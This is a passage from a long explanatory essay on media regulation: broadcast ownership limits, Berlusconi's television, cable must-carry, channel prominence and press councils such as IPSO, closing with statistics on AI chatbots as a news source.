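NBC and CBS sued. Mutual, which stood to gain affiliates, defended the rules in court beside the government, and the American Civil Liberties Union supported them. In May 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the rules. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that radio "inherently is not available to all", so the FCC did not violate free speech when it refused licences to stations because of their network contracts. He added that the case would be "wholly different" if the commission chose among applicants by their political views.

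The ruling in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* concerned contracts, but its reasoning about scarce frequencies applied much more broadly. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case calls that reasoning the cornerstone for the fairness doctrine and the equal-time rule.

Within months, NBC sold its second network, Blue, for $8 million to Edward Noble, who renamed it the American Broadcasting Company. ABC, whose licences the FCC tried to review early in 2026, owes its independence from NBC largely to an FCC rule. Anyone could check whether NBC still had two networks, and the rule gave an FCC chairman who disliked NBC's programmes no extra power over the company. But a third owner added little variety of opinion, because all three networks sold the same mass audience to the same advertisers.

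### Radio after 1996

The FCC also limited how many stations one company could own. From 1953 the national limit was seven AM and seven FM stations, and by 1994 the agency had raised it to 20 of each. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished the national limit for radio and let one company own up to eight stations in the largest local markets.

Companies immediately began buying stations. In six years, the number of commercial radio owners fell from roughly 5,100 to 3,400, although the number of stations rose slightly. Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200. A chain of that size suited the national talk shows that had multiplied since 1987.

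The evidence from music and talk formats is mixed on the common complaint that consolidation made radio uniform. The economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found in 2001 that mergers reduced the number of stations but increased the variety of formats among those that remained. An owner with six stations in a city gives each a different format so that they don't compete for the same listeners, though all six may share one newsroom or have none.

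One night in January 2002, a train derailed near Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of ammonia over the town. Clear Channel owned all six commercial radio stations there. The police could not reach anyone at the local station to broadcast a warning, and the company blamed the police for not using the automatic alert system. Both may have been at fault, but if the stations had had separate owners, the police could have called another one.

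For decades the ownership limits had spared the government from judging speech, but few people defended them in 1996. A handful of companies stood to make a lot of money from repeal, while each listener would lose a little local news and might not notice for years. A structural rule such as an ownership limit is harder for a politician to use against a critic than a content rule, but an industry can still get it repealed.

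### Italy: three channels before a law

Italy shows what can happen when ownership limits come only after an owner is established. The state had a monopoly on television until 1976. The Constitutional Court had upheld it in 1960 because it expected the state to be more impartial than private owners. In 1976 the court allowed private stations, but only local ones. Parliament, which had reformed the state broadcaster, RAI, in 1975, passed no law on how many stations one person could own or how stations could cooperate.

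Businessmen got round the local limit by arranging for nominally independent stations in different cities to show the same programme at the same time. Silvio Berlusconi launched Canale 5 this way in 1980, and three publishing groups set up rivals. The Constitutional Court held such arrangements illegal in 1981, yet by 1984 Berlusconi had bought two of the rivals, Italia 1 and Rete 4. In October 1984 magistrates in Turin and Rome moved to disconnect his transmitters. Bettino Craxi, the Socialist prime minister and Berlusconi's political sponsor, issued an emergency decree that removed the restriction, and parliament later made the decree law.

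According to *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017), the company that became Mediaset grew from 1,710 transmitters reaching about half the population in 1985 to 3,800 reaching 87 percent in 1987.

In 1990 Italy's parliament finally passed a general broadcasting law, named after the minister Oscar Mammì. It allowed one owner three national channels, the number Berlusconi already had. Five ministers, including Sergio Mattarella, the future president, resigned in protest. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the limit was too generous, but later laws left Berlusconi's channels in place. The company Centro Europa 7 won a national licence in 1999 but waited almost ten years for frequencies, because existing broadcasters, including Berlusconi's Rete 4, went on using them. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Italy to pay the company €10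 million.

Berlusconi entered politics a few months before the March 1994 election and won it. To see whether his Mediaset channels had helped, Durante and colleagues compared municipalities by the signal they received in 1985, within small areas that shared an electoral district and a local labour market. They used the same smooth-earth control that Wang used for Coughlin's broadcasts. Mediaset showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and films in the 1980s and had no news programmes until 1991, by which time almost everybody could receive it. Any lasting effect of early access should therefore come from entertainment.

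Towns where the signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1985 gave Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994. Comparing neighbouring towns that would have had almost the same signal over flat ground gives nearly the same figure. Signal strength had no such link with how towns voted from 1976 to 1992. The gap lasted through 2008, when it was 1.0 points, and vanished in 2013, when the same towns gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a comedian.

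Durante, Pinotti and Tesei also estimated how much all the entertainment of the 1980s added to Forza Italia's vote. Early towns had about seven years of Mediaset by 1990 and late ones about four, so they divided the 0.85-point difference by three to get 0.28 points a year. The average Italian had five and a half years, or about 1.5 points. On a similar assumption, Berlusconi's coalition would have lost 18 of the 463 seats that the two main coalitions contested directly in 1994 without this effect. These estimates are rough, because they treat a difference in signal strength as three years of viewing and assume that every year counted equally. The published version (2019) reaches the same main conclusion.

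The effect was concentrated among heavy viewers and was nearly 10 points among people who first got the channels before the age of 10 or after 55. Those who got them as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in politics. The older group became attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi. In the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante said that television had popularised a simple language that populist parties also used.

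Ownership probably explains only part of this. If soap operas made children less interested in politics, another owner's soap operas would have done the same, and the Five Star result suggests that any plain-speaking outsider could benefit. Loyal older viewers, by contrast, helped Berlusconi because he owned the channel they were used to. A regulator enforcing impartiality in the 1980s would have had no reason to act on either effect, because there was no political programme to complain about. A limit on channels per owner, set in 1976, would have reduced the advantage Berlusconi gained from older viewers.

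### Cable and the public access channel

American cable began in the late 1940s as a way to bring clear television signals to mountain towns. Cable companies use wires instead of scarce frequencies, so they escaped most of the rules on broadcast content. But they need a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets, and cities attached conditions to that permission.

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 let cities require cable companies to set aside channels for public, educational and government use, and barred the companies from editing the programs on them. Residents could usually book time on the public channels for free, first come, first served. Cities could charge a company up to 5 percent of its cable revenue, and many spent some of that money on studios and cameras.

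Access channels did more for unpopular speakers than the fairness doctrine had, because nobody had to show that a view was "responsible". When the Ku Klux Klan asked for time on the public channel in Kansas City, Missouri, in 1988, the city council abolished the channel to keep the Klan off. The Klan sued, and the council restored the channel in 1989.

Few people watched access channels, because a channel that anyone may fill has no schedule that viewers can learn to trust. Their funding also depends on cable subscriptions, which have been falling for years, so the move to streaming is weakening public access.

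### Must-carry, for a station that needs it

Cable raised a different problem for broadcasters. A cable company could drop a local station or move it to a channel number few people reached, and it had a reason to, because the two competed for local advertising. By 1992 about 60 percent of American homes with television had cable, most of those homes no longer used an aerial, and almost every community had only one cable company.

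Suppose, using invented figures, that a small independent station's area has a million homes, 600,000 of them with cable. The station earns $8 a year in advertising for each home it can reach and costs $5 million a year to run.

| | Homes reached | Income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On cable and over the air | 1,000,000 | $8.0 million | $3.0 million profit |
| Over the air only | 400,000 | $3.2 million | $1.8 million loss |

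If the cable company drops the station, the station closes, and the 400,000 homes without cable lose it too. Congress said it was acting for these households, many of which could not afford cable.

The Cable Act of 1992, which Congress passed over the president's veto, required cable systems to carry local stations. A system with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations that asked. A 60-channel system, for example, had to carry every such station up to a limit of 20, and could choose among them if more than 20 asked. Public stations had similar rights. Cable operators had to keep each station on its over-the-air channel number, could not interrupt its programmes and generally could not charge it.

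A station could give up its must-carry right and negotiate a fee instead. A popular network affiliate would do so, since subscribers would complain if the cable system dropped it. Stations with nothing to bargain with relied on must-carry.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted it

Cable operators and channels sued, arguing that the government was forcing them to transmit speech they hadn't chosen. In the Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy began by refusing to treat cable like broadcasting, because *Red Lion* rested on scarce frequencies and a cable could soon carry almost any number of speakers. A rule regulating the content of cable would therefore have to pass the same strict test as one for newspapers.

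Must-carry avoided that test because it did not depend on what anyone said. A station qualified by transmitting over the air at full power, whether it broadcast sermons, films or news in Spanish. A cable company's duty depended on its number of channels, so it could not reduce that duty by changing its programmes. Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers was different because an editor could avoid having to print replies by not criticising candidates.

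Kennedy also pointed out that even a newspaper with no local competitor cannot stop people from reading another paper. A cable company owns the wire into the house, so it can "silence the voice of competing speakers with a mere flick of the switch". He wrote that the First Amendment allows the government to stop private owners from blocking speech in this way.

The justices then had to apply a milder test, which asks whether the rule serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. They sent the case back for evidence. Three years later, in a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the Court upheld must-carry by five votes to four. Before the act, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year. The rule's burden was small, since 94.5 percent of systems had not had to drop any channel and stations had gained only 5,880 of about 500,000 cable channels nationwide.

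The evidence that stations needed the rule was weaker. Only 31 stations had closed in the years without must-carry, one of them after a tornado, while 263 had opened. The majority answered that Congress could act before the damage was done, and that judges only had to decide whether its prediction was reasonable. So the ruling shows that must-carry imposed little burden and had a legitimate purpose, but it is not strong evidence that the rule saved local television.

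In 1994, four justices argued that the rule was not neutral. The act praised local stations for their news and public affairs, which sounds like a preference for certain programmes. Kennedy replied that a station with no local news had the same right to be carried. He was correct. The FCC had confirmed in 1993 that even home shopping stations qualified, so the rule also protected programmes that few people thought worth protecting.

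Judgements about content can still come back through the definition of "local". When the FCC decides whether to enlarge a station's market, it considers, among other things, whether the station offers news or other service to the places that would be added. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief defending the agency in *Cablevision Sys. Corp. v. FCC* concerns the station WRNN. The FCC extended WRNN's market to communities on Long Island, and Cablevision then had to carry the station there.

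Kennedy considered must-carry neutral partly because the FCC had so little influence over what stations broadcast, and he said the objection might be stronger if the agency controlled content more closely. After the FCC's treatment of ABC in 2026, a cable company could argue that the government has pressured the stations the company must carry.

### What a channel number is worth

Congress protected channel numbers as well as carriage because it believed viewers overlook channels far down the list. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) measured how much channel position matters, using Fox News.

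Fox News began in 1996, when cable companies were adding dozens of channels and often gave each new one the next free number. Fox could therefore be channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in another for reasons unrelated to local politics. Someone who finishes a programme on a low-numbered channel and starts flicking upwards is more likely to stop at Fox on channel 25 than on channel 65. Each one-place increase in Fox's channel number reduced its viewing by about 0.17 minutes a week per household.

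A channel position better by one standard deviation, about 14 places, added roughly 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. Among people who watched those extra minutes because of the channel's position, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.3 points. That is equivalent to 7.2 points for an extra hour a week, although few people's viewing changed by nearly that much. A better position for MSNBC, which had far fewer viewers, had no measurable effect on votes.

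Cable companies do not appear to have given Fox lower channel numbers because towns were conservative. Fox's position did not predict how counties had voted in 1996, before the channel could have affected votes. Satellite subscribers, who all saw one national channel list, did not watch more Fox in places where its cable number was lower, as they should have if local taste had set that number. Among towns in the same county, the link between position and votes is weaker and less certain, so the exact figure deserves caution.

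A third of a point is a small effect, but it happened without anyone persuading viewers to choose Fox. A cable company with no political aim can shift votes by the way it numbers its channels, and one with a political aim could do so without changing any programme. The FCC recognised this power when Comcast, the largest cable company, took over NBC Universal, which owned MSNBC, and it required Comcast to place independent news channels such as Bloomberg near CNN and MSNBC. The effect does not depend on television, since people also favour the top of a list in telephone directories and survey questions. An AI assistant that names three sources offers a much shorter list than a cable system did.

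### Prominence on the television screen

Most British viewers used to find BBC One by pressing 1. A modern television opens on a screen of apps, and the company that makes the set or its software decides their order and can sell the best positions. Ofcom's *Designation of Public Service Broadcaster Internet Programme Services* explains that British law secured good positions for the public service channels in programme guides but did not cover online services until 2024.

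The Media Act 2024 requires the main television platforms to make the public service broadcasters' apps, and the programmes in them, available, prominent and easy to reach. Ministers and Ofcom divide the decisions between them:

- The minister names the platforms, on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom recommended 15 of them in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released final report to Secretary of State*.
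- The act itself names BBC iPlayer. Ofcom decides on the other broadcasters' apps by asking whether each makes a significant contribution to its broadcaster's public service duties, according to the law firm CMS's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms*.
- Ofcom writes the code that says what a platform has to do.

The minister accepted Ofcom's list and brought forward regulations in May 2026, according to a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Television Selection Services and Electronic Programme Guides* (2026). The code is more difficult because prominence is "obviously a subjective term", as Cross-Kovoor (2026) writes in *Ofcom Lays Out New PSB Prominence Code for CTV Platforms*. Under the American must-carry rules, an official could check whether a cable system carried a station on its own channel number. But a platform can put an app on the home screen below a row of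 advertisements, or leave the app's programmes out of its recommendations. Ofcom therefore has to decide how visible the apps and their programmes must be, on screens that the platforms keep redesigning.

Germany's interstate media treaty, in force since November 2020, goes further in one respect. Broadcasting as a whole must be easy to find from the first screen of a television interface, and the public channels must be easy to find within broadcasting. Private channels can earn the same treatment if they contribute especially to diversity. The state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and don't belong to any ministry, choose these channels for three years at a time. They look at how much news and regional coverage a channel carries, how much it produces itself, and whether it trains its staff.

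These criteria reward a commercial channel for keeping its newsroom, which must-carry never did. They also require officials to assess programmes. The German authorities assess categories such as hours of news, not opinions, but a government that controlled those authorities could use the same criteria to favour friendly channels.

Prominence rules also increase the reach of a public broadcaster that the government controls. If Hungary under Viktor Orbán had required every screen to show its public channels first, the rule would have steered viewers to a service whose editors were working for his party. Neither the British nor the German law makes prominence depend on the broadcaster's independence. A safer law would do so, for example by suspending prominence when a court found that the government had broken Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act.

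## Press councils and self-regulation

The prominence rules for television screens do not apply to newspapers. Newspapers in a modern democracy need no licence to which a regulator could attach conditions. Someone a paper has wronged can sue, which is slow and expensive, or complain to a press council, if the country has one and the paper has agreed to take part.

### The Hutchins Commission

The classic argument for holding the press accountable comes from the Commission on Freedom of the Press, which Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, largely funded in the 1940s. Robert Hutchins, who ran the University of Chicago, chaired it. Most of its 13 members were professors, and none was a working journalist.

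Nieman Reports' *1947* (1947), a digest of the commission's report, explains that when Americans adopted the First Amendment, presses were cheap and almost anybody with something to say could get it printed. By 1947 only one in 12 cities with a daily paper had competing dailies, so a few owners decided which facts and opinions reached everyone else. The commission thought the public would sooner or later regulate a press that served it badly, and that government action might cure the faults "only at the risk of killing the freedom in the process". It thought publishers could prevent this by making themselves accountable first.

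Zechariah Chafee, a law professor on the commission, asked whether the giants of the press should be "slain or persuaded to be good", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The members chose persuasion and proposed an agency, independent of the government and the press, that would be funded by gifts for a ten-year trial and report every year on the performance of the press. It would investigate lying and find out where minority groups could not get a hearing, but it could not issue orders. The members returned to this idea so often that Hutchins called it "our single remedy for all ills", according to American Heritage.

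Many publishers hated the report. The *Chicago Tribune* described it in a headline as a plan for a free press "(Hitler Style)", and nobody set up the agency. The commission had warned that if the press stayed irresponsible, "The Amendment will be amended." Nobody has amended it in nearly 80 years, and the Supreme Court's 1974 ruling against a right of reply in newspapers made the threat even less credible. British publishers have been less sure than American ones that they could safely ignore such warnings.

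### From complaint to remedy

A press council needs a code of conduct, a way for people to complain, a panel to judge the complaints and a remedy. Most British newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), and IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* describes a case that involved all four. After a man stabbed an 11-year-old girl in London's Leicester Square and a security guard stepped in to save her, Mail Online's homepage showed the guard's face near text about the "knifeman". Readers complained under the accuracy clause of the Editors' Code. The publisher replied that a smaller picture made clear whom the police had arrested. IPSO's Complaints Committee, where outsiders outnumber people from the press, found the layout misleading and required a correction.

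The complainants did not need a lawyer, and Mail Online had to print a few lines about a mistake that could have ruined a man's life. How well such an arrangement works depends on who funds the council, who sits on it, who can leave it and what it can order.

### Britain before 2011

A Royal Commission recommended a council for the British press in 1949. Publishers did little until an MP introduced a bill to create one, and the General Council of the Press first met in 1953. All its members came from the industry. In 1962 another Royal Commission threatened legislation unless the council included members of the public, and by 1964 the council had some.

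By the late 1980s popular newspapers openly scorned the Council. In 1990 a government committee under the lawyer David Calcutt gave the industry one more chance to regulate itself, and the publishers replaced the Council with the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). Editors wrote its code and a levy on publishers funded it. The PCC could require a paper to print a ruling but could not fine it. Calcutt reviewed it in 1993, judged it ineffective and recommended a statutory tribunal, which the government declined to create.

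Phone hacking exposed the weakness of Britain's Press Complaints Commission (PCC). Reporters at the *News of the World*, and a private detective the paper paid, listened to other people's voicemail in search of stories. Police caught the paper's royal editor in 2006, and the paper blamed a single rogue reporter. In 2009 the *Guardian* reported that hacking had been much more widespread. The PCC inquired and said it had seen no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it. But it could not demand documents or take evidence on oath, and it depended on money from the publishers it was questioning. In July 2011 the *Guardian* revealed that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The tabloid closed within a week, and the PCC withdrew its 2009 report.

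Charlotte Dewar, who worked at the PCC and now runs IPSO, told the trade magazine InPublishing that there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that British journalists had committed serious misconduct, including crimes, over many years.

The victims could hardly have complained because they did not know anyone had listened. A body that waits for complaints will miss this kind of wrongdoing even if it is fully independent and can impose heavy penalties.

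Publishers could also leave the PCC. Richard Desmond's company withdrew the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star* in early 2011, and people with complaints against those papers lost even the modest remedy the PCC offered. Any voluntary oversight body for AI companies would have the same weakness.

### Leveson and the costs penalty

Lord Justice Leveson, the judge Prime Minister David Cameron asked to investigate, reported in November 2012. He wanted the press to organise its own regulator, with independent leadership, the power to investigate and to impose fines of up to £1 million, and cheap arbitration for people who would otherwise have to sue. A separate body would check that the regulator met these standards, and an act of Parliament would give publishers reasons to join.

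Cameron objected to putting press regulation into law, so the parties settled on a Royal Charter, the kind of document that also governs the BBC. It created the Press Recognition Panel to check whether press regulators meet the Charter's standards. Most national and regional publishers instead signed contracts with IPSO, which opened in September 2014 and has never sought recognition. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Independent* and the *Evening Standard* stayed out of both IPSO and the recognition system and handle complaints themselves.

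Impress is the only regulator the Panel has approved, and it passed its latest review against the Charter's 29 criteria in 2025 (Press Recognition Panel, *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria*, 2025). It had 109 publishers, but no major newspaper, when Legal Futures published *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*. Editors who distrusted Impress pointed to its early funding, most of which came from a family trust of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. A regulator that doesn't depend on publishers for money needs another funder, who may have a grievance against them.

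Parliament wrote section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to push publishers to join a recognised regulator. The loser of an English lawsuit normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 would have changed this for claims that a recognised regulator's arbitration service could have handled. A publisher that had not joined such a regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs even if it won, while a member would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost.

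In this invented example, a libel case costs each side £200,000, and a winner who is awarded costs recovers them in full. The table shows the publisher's legal bill, excluding damages.

| | Ordinary rule | Section 40, member of a recognised regulator | Section 40, outside one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher wins | £0 | £0 | £400,000 |
| Publisher loses | £400,000 | £200,000 | £400,000 |

Under section 40, a paper outside the system would have faced a £400,000 bill for printing a story it could defend, unless the judge thought this unjust. A rich claimant with a hopeless case could have used that threat to frighten a small paper into dropping a true story. This was the best argument against the section, and it has force even if IPSO is feeble. Ministers never brought section 40 into force, and the Media Act 2024 repealed it.

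### Reading the complaint figures

In March 2026, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told editors that IPSO upholds only 1 percent of complaints and has never fined anyone, and asked whether the system needed to be more robust (Shipton, *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*). She also promised to "tread carefully and cautiously" (Tobitt, *Lisa Nandy ‘really concerned’ by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, 2026).

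IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025 and upheld 53, or about 1 percent, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* (2026). That percentage is a poor measure of IPSO because it made a final ruling on only 115 of the complaints, and it upheld 46 percent of those. The Press Council of Ireland's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and the *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) of the Schweizer Presserat, the Swiss press council, allow the same comparison.

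| Council and year | Received | Ruled on | Upheld | Share of received | Share of rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPSO, 2024 | 6,655 | 115 | 43 | 0.6% | 37% |
| IPSO, 2025 | 6,534 | 115 | 53 | 0.8% | 46% |
| Ireland, 2024 | 305 | 25 | 3 | 1.0% | 12% |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 178 | 45 | 20 | 11% | 44% |

(IPSO's 2024 total includes enquiries. The Irish ombudsman upheld three complaints, but two of those decisions fell on appeal.)

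IPSO upholds a small share of the complaints it receives, which reflects who complains as well as how it judges. In 2024 it found no possible breach of the code in 3,840 cases, and other people gave up or complained about publications it does not cover. A single article can also inflate the total. In December 2022 a column in *The Sun* about the Duchess of Sussex drew more than 25,000 complaints, and IPSO eventually upheld one from two representative groups. Slovenia's council found breaches in 61 percent of complaints in 2025, according to the Novinarsko častno razsodišče's *Poročilo o delu Novinarskega častnega razsodišča v letu 2025* (2026), but the gap between the two councils' rates does not show that Slovenian journalists behave that much worse than British ones.

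IPSO has never fined a publisher. It can impose fines of up to £1 million after a standards investigation, which it can open without a complaint, but it has never opened one. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), which is critical of IPSO, blames a rule that breaches must be both serious and systemic, and argues that either should be enough. IPSO's decision not to investigate formally seems proportionate in the case of the *Jewish Chronicle*, which published a freelance's unreliable articles about the war in Gaza in 2024. The paper removed the articles and apologised, and IPSO worked with it on its standards. The lack of a formal investigation into the *Express* is harder to defend, because IPSO published 12 rulings against it in 2025 alone, by Press Gazette's count.

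The Press Recognition Panel, whose own role would grow if publishers joined the recognised system, also criticises IPSO in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026). The panel says IPSO can't require an apology and advertises that 68 percent of investigations ended favourably for the complainant, although rulings and settlements in complainants' favour make up less than 4 percent of all recorded complaints.

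Publishers also have a say in IPSO's rules. The publishers it regulates voted on a recent change that gave IPSO more freedom to reject complaints without a personal letter of explanation, but people who complain had no vote. IPSO says the change frees staff for complaints that might succeed, and it may well do so.

AI is adding to the volume of complaints to press councils, which rely on the effort of writing a complaint to discourage frivolous ones. IPSO received 25,000 complaints about coverage of Misan Harriman, who heads the Southbank Centre in London, and told the Information Commissioner that it suspected AI had generated some of them, according to Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints*. The Slovenian council reports that complaints drafted with AI are often badly reasoned, so it has to ask for more detail, which slows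 the process.

### The National News Council

The United States tried a national press council from 1973 to 1984. Foundations paid for it, and its members included journalists and people from outside the news business. It heard complaints about national news organisations and published its findings. No publisher or network had to join, answer its questions or report its findings.

The *New York Times* thought cooperating would encourage regulation, and announced, "We will not furnish information or explanations to the council." ABC also refused to cooperate, and NBC was unenthusiastic, according to Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite*. CBS News's president, Richard Salant, disagreed because he thought everyone had the right to look over his shoulder "except the Government".

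In October 1973, a few months after the council began, President Nixon called network news "outrageous, vicious and distorted". The council pursued the charge even though the White House would not cooperate (Fisk, 1973, *News Council to Pursue Nixon's TV News Complaint*). Editors who had watched Nixon's aides threaten the networks with fairness complaints had some reason to fear that any new body that judged the press would end up serving the president.

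The refusals hurt the council more than they would have hurt a regulator with legal powers. The council's only penalty was publicity, and the organisations it judged controlled most of that. If the *Times* would not explain itself, a finding rested on one side's evidence, and few people learned of findings the *Times* did not report. A little-known council also struggles to raise money. The council died "from lack of money and media cooperation", according to the American Journalism Review.

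The editors probably had less to fear from the National News Council than they thought. *The Legitimacy and Moral Authority of the National News Council (USA)* concludes that the council applied conventional standards, repeatedly stressed the First Amendment rights of the organisations it judged, and broke its own by-laws by letting its media members dominate. When Mike Wallace of CBS campaigned for news councils in the 1990s, the Los Angeles Times' *Leave the Press to the Court of Public Opinion* called the idea a "mangy creature" that returned every decade or so. Minnesota's council, the best known of the local ones, closed in 2011.

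### Sweden: publish the ruling and pay the fee

Swedish press organisations founded their press council, often called the oldest in the world, in 1916. Since 1969 complaints have gone first to an ombudsman, who tries to arrange a correction or a reply, dismisses weak cases and can send serious ones to the council. A judge chairs the council, and its other members come from the press organisations and the public. A paper that loses must publish the ruling and pay a fee, which is roughly 30,000 kronor (about $3,000) for larger papers.

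A national newspaper can easily afford the fee, which mainly serves to make the papers that cause the work cover more of its cost, on top of what the press organisations contribute. Papers that lose a case mostly mind having to print, under their own name, that they broke the profession's rules. No law requires them to print this, but almost all of them do.

In the 1960s, Swedish politicians alarmed by intrusive reporting discussed legislation, and the press responded by creating the ombudsman, adding public members to the council and introducing the fee. But papers still comply more than 50 years after that threat. Sweden is a small country where publishers, editors and journalists belong to strong national associations, which probably helps. Libel suits against newspapers also rarely succeed there, so the council is often the only practical remedy. Copying the fee would not reproduce these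 conditions in another country.

### Ireland and Denmark: help from the law

Irish publishers created their press council in 2007, after the government published a privacy bill they feared. Seven of its 13 directors represent the public interest, and an independent committee selects them after advertising the posts. The other six come from the press. Member publications pay for the council and must print decisions against them. The ombudsman's office has a staff of three and accepts complaints only from people personally affected by an article.

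The justice minister formally recognised the council in 2010 under the Defamation Act 2009. Membership can now help a publisher that defends an article in court as fair and in the public interest, because the judge or jury can consider how well it followed the council's code. A publisher outside the council can try to show that it met equivalent standards. The benefit of membership is modest, partly because the defence has rarely succeeded, but joining has almost no legal downside.

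The Irish council also speaks for the press. At the launch of its 2024 report, its chair, Rory Montgomery, urged the government to pass a long-delayed defamation bill (*Government should sign defamation bill into law 'without further delay'*, The Irish Times, 2025). He may be right about the bill, but complainants might doubt the impartiality of a council that both rules on complaints against the press and lobbies for it.

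Denmark went further in 1991, when the Media Liability Act created a press council by law. The act automatically covers printed newspapers and magazines and licensed broadcasters. Online outlets can choose to register, and those that do get legal rights such as the protection of sources. The justice minister appoints members nominated by lawyers, journalists, editors and a public education body. An editor who refuses to publish a ruling can face a fine or a short prison sentence.

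| Council | Who pays | Who sits on it | Who can leave | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPSO | Publishers | A majority from outside the press | Any publisher, when its contract ends | A correction or ruling in print; fines, so far unused |
| National News Council | Foundations | Journalists and the public | Nobody had to cooperate | Nothing |
| Sweden | Press organisations, and papers that lose | A judge, the press and the public | Any paper | A printed ruling and a fee |
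| Ireland | Member publications | Seven public members, six from the press | Any member | A printed ruling |
| Denmark | The media | Lawyers, journalists, editors and the public | Print and broadcasters can't | A published ruling, with criminal penalties for refusal |

Compulsory membership did not make the Danish council better at finding hidden misconduct. In 2014 a former employee of the gossip magazine *Se og Hør* revealed that it had paid someone with access to payment-card records to track celebrities and members of the royal family. The police and the courts dealt with the case. As with phone hacking, the victims had not known there was anything to complain about.

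### Does self-regulation need a threat?

People often say that the press regulates itself only when politicians threaten to do it instead, and the dates mostly fit. British publishers created or reformed their council after threats in the early 1950s, in 1962, in 1990 and after Leveson. Swedish publishers did so in the 1960s, and Irish publishers in 2007. The United States, where the First Amendment makes threats to regulate newspapers hard to believe, never had a national council that major outlets accepted.

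But founding a council does not ensure that it works well. For ten years, IPSO operated while a minister could have brought section 40 into force at any time, yet it never issued a fine or opened a standards investigation. It has done neither since the repeal. It upheld 52 complaints in 2023, 43 in 2024 and 53 in 2025, so the end of the threat had no obvious effect. This is weak evidence, because the Conservatives had promised repeal since 2017 and publishers may have stopped worrying long before 2024.

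This is probably because publishers do what it takes to end the threat, and setting up a new council is usually enough. Ministers then lose interest, especially those who want friendly coverage at the next election. So threats tend to produce new councils after scandals, and then for years nobody outside the press has much reason to check on them. Sweden is the main exception, because the press's own associations maintained its council's standing.

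It is much harder to say whether any of these councils changed how journalists behave. Research that IPSO commissioned from the University of Sheffield in 2018 found that IPSO's member publishers had become better at handling complaints and correcting errors. Those improvements have some value, but they don't show that reporting improved, and IPSO paid for the study.

### The press's reply

Publishers answer that any law behind a press regulator gives the government a way to influence it. Lord Faulks, then IPSO's chair, welcomed the repeal of section 40 because it removed a legal means by which Parliament, and through it the government, might influence or control the press. The Royal Charter's defenders point out that ministers can't amend it without two-thirds majorities in both Houses of Parliament. But that protection rests partly on an ordinary act, which a simple majority could repeal.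 A single party can also win a two-thirds majority, as Fidesz did in Hungary at one election.

The Danish and Irish records are evidence against the publishers' fear. Denmark's council has operated under statute for more than 30 years without being used against the government's critics, and Irish papers attack ministers as freely as they did before 2010. But governments in both countries have mostly respected limits on their power over the press, and the FCC's use of old powers against ABC shows that a legal power can do no harm for decades before someone uses it.

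The argument has now moved to which news should be prominent online. In June 2026 the British government proposed making trusted news easier to find on social media (*Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*). The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) argues that only publishers whose regulator has been independently assessed should get this benefit, along with the privileges the Online Safety Act gives recognised news publishers. It says this would keep the government from deciding who is trustworthy. The News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, replies that making visibility depend on a government-backed definition of trust endangers editorial independence, according to InPublishing's *Government's prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association*. It also warns that a paper outside the scheme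 might break a story and then see a public broadcaster's version placed above its own.

The publishers have an obvious commercial interest here, but their argument is stronger when recognition brings a larger benefit. An Irish minister who withdrew recognition from the press council would deprive its members of a small advantage in a few libel cases. If a British paper's reach on social media depended on recognition, the paper could lose a large part of its audience without it, and a government with a grudge would have a much stronger reason to try to influence the Panel.

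## How AI assistants differ from broadcasters

A social media site that favours trusted news still shows the newspaper's own headline and name, while an AI assistant turns what the paper published into a new text. Ten percent of people now use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use is 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest, and only 1 percent of people call a chatbot their main source of news.

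These figures miss much of the political use. Someone who asks what identification she needs to vote would probably call that getting information, not news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon 2026) reports that 38 percent of people in six countries had used generative AI for information in the past week, up from 11 percent in 2024. It also reports that 57 percent had seen AI-written answers in search results, many without looking for them.

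Ofcom found that one in five Britons use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). But Press Gazette reports that the Reuters Institute's survey found no rise in chatbot use for news in Britain or the United States. Both findings could be right if Ofcom also counted people who read AI summaries in search results.

### The path of an answer

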